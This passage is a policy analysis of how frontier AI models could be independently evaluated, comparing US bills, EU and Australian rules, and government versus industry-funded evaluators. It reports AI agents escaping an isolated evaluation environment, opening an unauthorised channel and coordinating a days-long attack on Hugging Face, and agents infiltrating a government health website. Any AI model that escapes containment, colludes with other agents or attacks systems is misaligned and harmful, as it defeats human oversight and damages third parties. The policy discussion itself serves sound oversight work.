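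To be licensed as a verifier, an applicant must submit its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and explain how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must also find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is stricter than independence from one client. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete or the verifier loses its independence, among other grounds.

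A verifier's licence must also be revoked if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it reported the problem, that it recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill weakens another incentive by making licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

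The developer must give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. The Illinois text mentions only materials. Access to personnel matters because an engineer may know that the company cut a test short even if no document records it. The verifier must disclose any material limit on access in its report, and a developer that withholds access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

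A court would have to settle a serious dispute, and that could take longer than the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority with binding powers for such cases. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding information.

**Reporting.** The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. If a report arrived on 1 March, the timetable would be:

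- by 15 March, the developer tells the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations;
- by 22 March, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate;
- by 31 March, the developer sends the government a follow-up report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

Frontier AI can change a lot in six months, so the verifier must file a supplemental report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This gives the findings a statutory check, but the bill does not require a different verifier to carry it out, so the same verifier could be asked to confirm its own work.

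Under the bill's standard, safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping human control.

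No benchmark can measure the balance between benefits and catastrophic risk. A verifier might establish that a model helps an amateur with six of ten steps towards making a pathogen, but would still have to estimate the chance of an attack and weigh it against benefits in medicine or software. The standard allows more risk when the claimed benefits are larger. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the verdict, so a lenient verdict would be hard to challenge.

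**Corrective action.** The IVO section penalises a developer for not responding to the verifier's recommendations, but not for responding that it won't follow them. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when corrective action is compulsory, and much of the regime's strength would depend on those regulations.

**The start date.** The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after the first licence goes to an organisation with the capacity to do the work. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, the largest companies would have about 18 months before the duty began, and longer if suitable applicants were scarce. They are likely to be scarce, because Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier companies' own staff and contractors.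 The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' number, capacity and independence.

### Optional designation in California

California uses the same name for a much weaker arrangement. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

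No developer has to hire one of these organisations, because the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model. It also gives a designated IVO no right of access, so a contract with the developer sets the terms. The developer may pay market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Customers could look up an auditor in the registry, but the auditor would still need a developer's invitation to audit its model.

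The sponsors originally wanted a more ambitious institution. In June, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, described a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials that would write voluntary safety standards. The final law dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency.

Developers do have one legal reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Connecticut offers a similar benefit in a pilot programme with up to five approved IVOs. How much this benefit matters depends on how often courts hear such cases, and a developer that expects a poor result can skip the audit. SB 813 is best understood as a way to build a pool of credible evaluators that a later law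 could make compulsory.

### Power to stop a release

An evaluator with full access may still be unable to prevent harm if nobody can act on its findings. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both connect private evaluators to a government power to stop a model, but differ on whether the government must go to court first.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify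 the order, and can then take the case to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk". The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

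Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Read literally, this would rule out a repeat of June 2026, when the department suspended access to Anthropic's own models without going to a judge.

Requiring a court order affects whether a model stays available while the facts are in dispute. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can disable hospital networks, and the developer calls the test unrealistic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, and the model would stay off the market while the developer challenged it. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could keep the model available until the department persuaded a judge to issue an order. A judge could act quickly in an emergency, but the government would have to prove its case first, possibly with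 incomplete evidence.

There are good reasons to involve a judge. A shutdown could cost a company billions of dollars and cut off customers who depend on the model, and an administration might use the power to punish a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and expiry dates address these concerns while still allowing a fast shutdown.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as a comparison, has a different kind of power. It requires a manufacturer to show that a new type of aircraft meets safety standards before it enters service. If the evidence is inconclusive, the aircraft stays on the ground, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model in use. The draft may be a compromise Anthropic thinks Congress could pass, but it is considerably weaker than the agency Amodei has called for.

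A separate criticism of the thresholds comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who argue that rules built around catastrophic risk favour an agenda set by developers and neglect smaller, far more common harms. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed so far involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. The draft's power might still have been available in those cases, because its test is what a model could foreseeably do, not what it has already done. But the disclosures suggest that the government would usually be arguing about a forecast, which is harder to prove in court than past damage.

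### Licensing companies and creating a regulator

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would regulate entry to the AI industry. Her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, is a framework and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that it is modelled on the system for national banks. Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

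The framework would also require developers to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and obtain federal approval before release. Government officials and certified non-profits could test the system again once it was in use, and federal inspectors could order a company to shut it down. Charter fees would fund the authority, so a developer could not reduce its budget by declining to commission tests.

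This is the widest set of powers in any of the American proposals here and best fits the FAA comparison, but it also has the most obvious practical problems. A vote in Congress on each large company's charter would turn a judgement about competence into a political contest. A ten-year charter would be little evidence of the safety of a model released in its ninth year, so safety would depend mostly on the system-by-system approval. The framework also does not define an "AI company". Its proposals to place union representatives on boards and to separate AI companies from cloud providers may be worthwhile, but they would widen the opposition to its testing provisions.

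Australia plans a dedicated regulator without a charter for every company. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
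- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when standards and rules change.

The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, and the new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Separating testing from enforcement could let the institute maintain working relationships with developers while the regulator handled violations. The separation would fail if the institute were reluctant to share its findings with the regulator.

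The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website. The government had called the company's disclosure inadequate, and incident reporting will probably be a central part of the law. There is no draft legislation, start date or definition of a frontier AI company yet. It is unclear whether "allow independent evaluation" means a company must admit an evaluator chosen by the regulator or may choose its own. The first would be close to the EU's powers, while the second could amount to an Illinois-style audit.

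### The powers compared

| | Who evaluates? | What access is guaranteed? | Who pays? | What follows a bad finding? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the June order | Government staff | None without the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | No sanction; the developer decides | Executive order in force |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Documents, the model and source code, on request | The Commission | Required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines for refusal | Law; enforceable since August 2026 |
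| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor chosen by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | Publication of a redacted report | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A federally licensed IVO hired by the developer | Unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | A response to the government; an emergency order if the risk is imminent | House bill |
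| California SB 813 | A state-designated IVO, if the developer wants one | None beyond the contract | Usually the developer | No sanction under the law | Law; designation criteria due by 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Unclear | Unclear | A report within 72 hours if the risk is imminent; a halt if a judge agrees | Private draft |
| Charter framework | Government facilities, with certified non-profits for systems in use | Testing before release and in use | Charter fees for the authority | Refusal of approval, or a shutdown order | Framework, not introduced |
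| Australia's plan | Independent evaluators, not yet specified | A duty to allow evaluation, details unclear | Unclear | "Significant penalties" for breaching duties | Government plan |

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table under which a public body can already test a model without the developer's agreement. American states have so far legislated for private auditors, and the audit provisions in Illinois and California do not allow the state to order an evaluator to examine a model before release. The FRONTIER Act would close much of that gap for the largest companies. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law is one of its intended targets.

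### Prospects in Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was still with two House committees in September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It has support in both parties and partial support from the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI had endorsed parts of the bill, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

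Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills on frontier safety but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A stronger bill may therefore pass the House more easily in 2027 but have more difficulty getting the president's signature.

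## The case for industry-funded review: speed and expertise

Supporters of industry-funded review think government will always be far behind AI developers, because it writes rules slowly and pays too little to hire people who understand the models. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, the largest developers would probably not need a licensed verifier until the second half of 2028. In 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, makes the arguments about both speed and pay in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He wants a self-regulatory organization (SRO) whose members pay for evaluators and testing equipment, so that neither depends on annual votes in Congress.

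### The speed argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Frontier models change faster than governments can change their rules.
2. Tests designed for older models miss the risks of newer ones.
3. A private body can revise its tests faster than a government can.

If all three are true, a private body should be in charge of the tests.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on 3 September. The models' abilities are also growing quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubled about every seven months over six years. Growth since 2024 looks faster, with a doubling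 time of 89 days according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

To issue a binding rule, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and publish a final text. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 16 federal rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The office chose the rules as case studies, so the average is only a rough guide. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 100-fold during a four-year rulemaking.

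Tests go out of date, although people disagree about how quickly. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. METR told job applicants in 2026 that its best-known test, Time Horizon, was close to saturation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects the tests CAISI builds to run "for many years before needing major updates".

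IFP could be right about tests of a fixed question, such as whether a model can teach a novice to make a particular pathogen, because the answer matters however capable models become. But IFP also says that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what it can do at its best, so they have to do new work for each model even when the question stays the same. An old test also can't reveal a danger that its designers never considered.

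The third premise is the weakest. METR needs nobody's permission to replace Time Horizon, yet it expects to take another 6 to 18 months to get the next version running on models. An industry-funded body would also have to write tasks hard enough for new models and check that the scoring works, so it would save only the time a government spends on legal procedure.

A supervised SRO would not save all of that time either. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC normally waits at least 30 days after publishing a significant FINRA rule change before approving it. It has 45 days to decide or open a longer review, can extend this to 90 days, and must decide within 240 days. These limits do not include the time FINRA takes to draft the rule. The process is still much faster than the average in the 2009 study, and it is the best evidence for the speed argument. Hoefer would let a federal supervisor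 approve, reject or rewrite an AI body's binding rules, which would protect the public but reduce the time saved.

### A test needed within six weeks

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Business Standard reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack that lasted several days. If evaluators had decided on the day of the disclosure that every new model needed a test for this behaviour, they would have had 44 days before OpenAI began rolling out Astra. The test would place many copies of the model in separate environments and check whether they made contact and worked together to break out.

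The table shows how each institutional form could have introduced the test, assuming that the bodies and powers already existed, although most of them did not exist in the United States.

| | Fastest route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | Developers or invited evaluators start work on 21 July | A developer declines, and nobody runs the test |
| Supervised SRO | Staff add the test under a rule that already lets them choose tests | A new rule; on the SEC's timetable, a decision between 20 August 2026 and 18 March 2027, plus drafting time |
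| Licensed private verifiers | A verifier adds the test to its methods, or the government orders an extra assessment | The agency rewrites its licensing rules first |
| Public agency that tests | Staff add the test to their own technical protocol | A federal rule that contains the test; July 2027 at the fastest pace in the 2009 study, mid-2030 at the average pace |

Each form of review had a way to begin on 21 July. The long delays occur when the test itself has to be written into a binding rule. CAISI could have started writing this test in July without rulemaking, but it could not have made OpenAI submit Astra to it. The EU's AI Office could also have written a test, and from 2 August it had the power to demand access to a model to investigate a systemic risk.

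A private body's timetable can also be too slow. If Hassabis's Standards Body had made a quarterly update on 1 July, the next would have come on 1 October, four weeks after Astra's launch. The body would have needed an emergency procedure to update sooner.

Hassabis wants the tests kept secret, and putting them in a binding rule would also make that hard. An agency has to publish a draft rule, so developers would see the tests in it. An SRO would have the same problem if it had to publish the tests for comment before its supervisor approved them.

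Six weeks might still be too short to build a good test. A hurried one could wrongly count harmless communication between agents as an attempt to escape. Frequent changes to the test also make results harder to compare, because a lower failure rate could mean a safer model or an easier test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some tasks the same across versions.

Brundage and colleagues warn that overly rigid auditing standards can lead auditors to tick boxes and miss real dangers, while overly flexible ones can let companies look for an auditor who will give the opinion they want. A body that can change its tests quickly therefore also needs someone who can question those changes.

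### Duties in law, methods in guidance

Advocates of a statute can accept most of the speed argument. They reply that a law can set the duty and leave the method to technical guidance. For example, a law might require developers to test for serious cyber risks using up-to-date methods. An agency would publish those methods and revise them as models changed, without new legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same division for auditing, with lasting general goals and practices that change with the technology. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has a general standard for what financial auditors should achieve.

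The European Union has tried this approach with mixed results. A code of practice explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Work on the code began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published it about nine months later, on 10 July 2025. That is fast by the standards of federal rulemaking, but it was ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The delay was about as long as the gap between METR's evaluation of Sol and the launch of Astra.

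The Act's technical standards for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are much further behind. The Commission wanted them by 30 April 2025. In October 2025 the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. Both bodies are private associations, and industry experts do much of the drafting. They work by consensus, and an AI standards body that needed competing developers to agree could be slow for the same reason.

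Guidance also usually isn't legally binding, so a developer can say that a different method meets the duty equally well, and the regulator then has to show that it does not. A supervised SRO could make a specific test compulsory within months. An agency could match that only if a statute required developers to take whatever tests the agency designates.

The speed argument is most persuasive against writing technical details into a statute, such as the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, which only Congress could lower. A statute could instead let an agency set and update capability thresholds like those Hassabis proposes.

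### Waiting for a budget

A public agency can change a test protocol quickly but still wait a long time for the money to use it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the budget calendar of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI. In June 2026, Congress was still working on the budget for the year starting that October, while the administration was preparing its request for the following year. A need identified in July 2026, too late for the first of these budgets, would get no new money until October 2027, about 15 months later.

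This has already affected CAISI. The administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (IFP puts the new figure at $27 million). IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it describes as a large advance in cyberattack capability. The request was therefore out of date before Congress could vote on it.

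An SRO could raise its fees within the year, if its rules allowed and its members did not block the increase. A public agency also has some ways to get money without waiting for the next budget. IFP suggests moving money from elsewhere in NIST, using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, or selling evaluations to other agencies. It considers the smaller measures inadequate as a permanent solution. A levy on developers, set by statute and paid directly to the agency, would solve the problem more reliably.

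### The expertise argument

The premises of the expertise argument are that most people who can test frontier models work in industry, that government pay cannot attract enough of them, and that an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire them.

The first two have good support. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource for any evaluation body and say that expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. IFP adds that companies keep much of their knowledge about their models secret for competitive reasons. An engineer who has just left a developer may therefore know about weaknesses that outside researchers can't read about. At a House hearing on 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director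 tells lawmakers*). He wants CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty".

Industry fees could close the pay gap. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that fees would let a self-regulatory organization (SRO) pay market wages, free of government salary limits. Three existing evaluators show how much pay and institutional form matter.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | METR |
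|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Government institute | Centre within the US Commerce Department | Private non-profit |
| Money | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a technology loan | About $71 million in commitments, as reported; annual budget unclear |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | No reliable public figure | About 35, as reported |
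| Pay for technical staff | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 adverts | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary scale; more under special rules | $250,000 to $450,000 for one research role; up to $503,000 elsewhere |
| Main source of funds | UK taxpayers | US taxpayers | Donations |

The British figure is an estimate from two comparisons. The Associated Press ratio of eight to one implies about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. It puts CAISI's funding at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, which implies almost $90 million for UK AISI. The two estimates are therefore closer than the ratios suggest.

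### Pay at CAISI and the UK AISI

CAISI's pay is well below METR's. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. That is 78% of the bottom and 43% of the top of the range advertised in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. IFP notes that special hiring rules already allow CAISI to pay senior researchers more, but the rules for senior scientists capped pay at about $226,000 in 2025, so they would not close the gap.

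CAISI is also short of money to hire people at any salary. IFP estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the eventual figure should be closer to $100 million. Market pay would raise IFP's estimates considerably, because they assume that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. If an engineer costs $1 million, as Thomas estimates, the money for 100 employees would pay for only 35.

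The UK AISI is the best counterexample to the claim that governments cannot recruit. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, roughly $190,000 at recent exchange rates. That is close to the top of the ordinary US federal scale, yet AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. About half of the highest salary came from a technical allowance on top of normal civil service pay. The British government therefore paid specialists more without creating a private body or abandoning its usual pay scale.

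Pay in London and Washington is not fully comparable, because AI researchers in Britain often have less lucrative alternatives than those in America. But a modest salary may also be easier to accept at an institution with influence and a secure budget. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so researchers there can expect the government to listen.

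CAISI has found it easier to recruit people than to keep them. Transformer describes its technical team as small but among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reports, and the centre had no permanent leader in November. A higher salary would not have prevented Burns's removal, and other researchers may now hesitate to take a post they could lose within a week.

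### METR and its donors

METR is a useful test of the claim that private pay solves the problem. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, but Business Standard, citing a Business Insider interview, reports that METR, which then had around 35 employees, had difficulty hiring enough researchers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the shortage was of talent, not money.

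METR has grown since it began, despite difficulty hiring. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June it recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, gave some contractors permanent jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer. This suggests that good pay helps, but that even a well-funded private evaluator cannot expand as fast as it would like.

METR can offer market salaries with money from philanthropists and governments, so its example does not support the case for industry fees in particular. It relies on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies, although it uses substantial amounts of free computing credit from them. The UK AISI is one of its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

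Business Standard reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR's own description of its funding lists many donors but gives no total, so the figure is second-hand. Donors also often spread commitments over several years, so it isn't an annual budget. If the figure is roughly right, METR raised almost as much in half a year as the UK AISI receives in a full year. Donations on that scale could fund a large evaluator for a while, but donors can change their priorities, and a regulator needs reliable income.

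### The shortage of auditors

Qualified people are scarce, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues want an audit team to cover AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists in areas such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of these skills, so the researchers expect audits to need subcontracting for some time, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. For example, a large accounting firm could manage an audit while specialised AI organisations ran the technical tests.

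Compulsory audits could quickly use up the supply of evaluators. As a rough calculation, suppose the law requires two assessments a year at each of six companies, and each assessment takes ten people three months. That would occupy 30 people full time, nearly METR's entire reported staff, including those who do not test models. Larger teams or more frequent releases would raise the total.

In the short term, an industry-funded body with high salaries could make this shortage worse for everyone else. If it hired 20 evaluators from METR and the UK AISI, the world's supply of independent evaluators would stay the same. The supply grows only when the body attracts people from the developers or trains new ones. Market pay helps most with recruiting from developers, whose staff would otherwise take the largest pay cut.

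Brundage and colleagues propose training programmes and tiered accreditation, so that people can qualify for simple audits before taking on harder ones. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality. They warn that auditors will cut corners if a law demands more than they can deliver. This is a good argument for introducing compulsory audits in stages, whether the auditors work for an SRO, a licensed firm or a government.

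Better tools could also let a small number of experts do more. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, free of charge, and at least one government unit has adopted it. A public body can benefit from a tool without employing the people who build it, but it still needs staff who can tell when the results are wrong.

### What a statute could also grant

Most of the advantages that supporters claim for an industry-funded body come from its funding and hiring rules, and a legislature could give a public body both. US law already lets the SEC and the main banking regulators set their own pay scales outside the ordinary federal system. Congress created the PCAOB as a non-profit outside the civil service, and Brundage and colleagues value it partly because such bodies can pay more than the government. A levy could give a public agency steady funding, as the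 fees in Jayapal's charter framework would. A statute could also let the agency's staff change their tests without writing a new regulation.

Congress has kept CAISI at about $10 million a year for three years, despite bipartisan support for more. Someone who thinks Congress will not pay for a capable agency can reasonably prefer an industry-funded body that could start work sooner. But the British experience shows that this judgement about American politics does not apply to governments in general.

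A private body has some advantages that would be harder for a government agency to reproduce. It can borrow employees from the developers, and the Lawfare proposal would have them serve on the technical committees that write audit rules. The main federal exchange programme brings in staff from universities, non-profits and state governments but not from companies. Borrowed engineers would know the newest models, although they would have a conflict of interest if they expected to return to their employers. A private body can also hire foreign researchers more easily, since most US federal jobs are open only to citizens. This would help less with tests that involve classified information.

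Independence from the current government is probably the most valuable of these advantages. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were later asked to report informally to a White House office. METR continued to publish. An administration could stop working with METR, but it cannot dismiss METR's director or order METR to withhold a report. An industry-funded body would have the same protection from politicians, but METR has it without depending on the companies it evaluates.

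## The case for statutory authority: compulsion and public accountability

METR can publish a report that a developer dislikes, but it cannot examine a model if the developer refuses. Supporters of statutory authority therefore argue that only a law can compel an unwilling company. They also argue that institutions accountable to the public should make decisions about risks to the public. These arguments need to be assessed separately, because someone could accept the first and still want a private body to run the compulsory tests.

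### Why a developer might refuse

Suppose an outside laboratory offers to test two new models for help with biological weapons. One developer has already run such tests and found little, while the other has found a weakness that would take three months to fix. The outside test would take a few weeks of the first developer's staff time, but it could make the second miss its launch date. The second developer therefore has more reason to refuse, so a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss the model that most needs checking. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, accepts that most developers cooperate with CAISI but objects that they can withdraw at any time.

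Refusing a test would expose an unsafe developer only if customers cared about the test and couldn't think of an innocent reason for the refusal. In theory, if those conditions held and safe developers always agreed to be tested, customers would assume that a developer that refused was unsafe. Developers with minor problems would then agree too, so that nobody confused them with the worst, and eventually only the worst would refuse. But many customers choose a model mainly for what it can do, and a frontier developer can cite trade secrets, a tight schedule or doubts about the evaluator.

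Competition gives even a careful company a reason to do less safety work. *Radical Optionality* accepts that developers have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations, but argues that pressure to move quickly can still lead them to spend too little on safety. A table with invented figures shows how. Companies A and B are about to launch rival models, and each can either rush or take two extra months to test fully. The figures are profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

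| Invented payoffs | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A rushes** | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B tests fully, A earns 13 by rushing and 10 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 4 by testing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so each earns 6. Each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

Unlike a promise to test, a penalty changes these figures. If every company that rushed were fined 4, the 13 would become 9 and the 6 would become 2, so each company would do better by testing, whatever its rival did. Any fine above 3 would be enough if companies that rushed were always caught, but if the regulator caught only half of them, the fine would have to be above 6. A regulator with poor access to the companies therefore needs much larger penalties.

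A voluntary agreement is easier to sustain because companies launch more than one model. Suppose A and B expect to compete indefinitely, and each will test only as long as the other always has. A company that rushes gains 3 in that round and loses 4 in every later one. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if each company values the next round's profits at least 43% as much as the current round's, which patient rivals could do.

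However, each would also have to see whether the other had really tested, and an early lead must not decide all later rounds. The second condition may be getting harder to meet. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it expects AI that speeds up AI development to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. In it, rushing hurts the companies themselves, for instance through accidents that drive customers away. If other people bore most of the damage, each company might earn 11 when both rushed. They would then prefer rushing to testing together, and neither would want an agreement, even one it could enforce. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns of this "race to the bottom", in which companies cut corners and society bears the harm. It proposes an enforceable agreement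 on safety standards that apply equally to all companies.

A supervised SRO with compulsory membership could also impose the fine in this example. The compulsion argument therefore supports backing the tests with law, but it does not show that government staff should run them.

### Refusals and withdrawals

Large AI companies have joined some voluntary schemes and stayed out of others. xAI stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, as Lawfare noted, and more companies stayed out of the Paris call. Canada's government named ten company signatories to the call, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several of these do not build the most capable general-purpose models. Synthesia, for example, makes software that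 generates videos of speaking avatars.

| | Frontier Model Forum, April 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three, so a voluntary scheme cannot count on covering every major developer. The gaps don't show that the companies with the most to hide stay away, because OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, joined all three. A company may also stay out because it dislikes the wording or fears a lawsuit. The Paris call remains open to new signatories.

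Joining may simply have required very little of the Paris signatories. BetaKit reports that they agreed to independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. But the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company with a dangerous model has little reason to refuse a scheme that is unlikely to find the danger.

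Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence for the argument about competition. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It could drop that pledge because it had written it itself, and it did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the table's terms, Anthropic was unwilling to accept 4 while a rival took 13.

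The change shows that Anthropic, one of the developers most willing to join safety schemes, would not promise to hold back alone. It does not show that the company later released an unsafe model, and the public may even learn more from a realistic policy than from a pledge the company would have broken under pressure.

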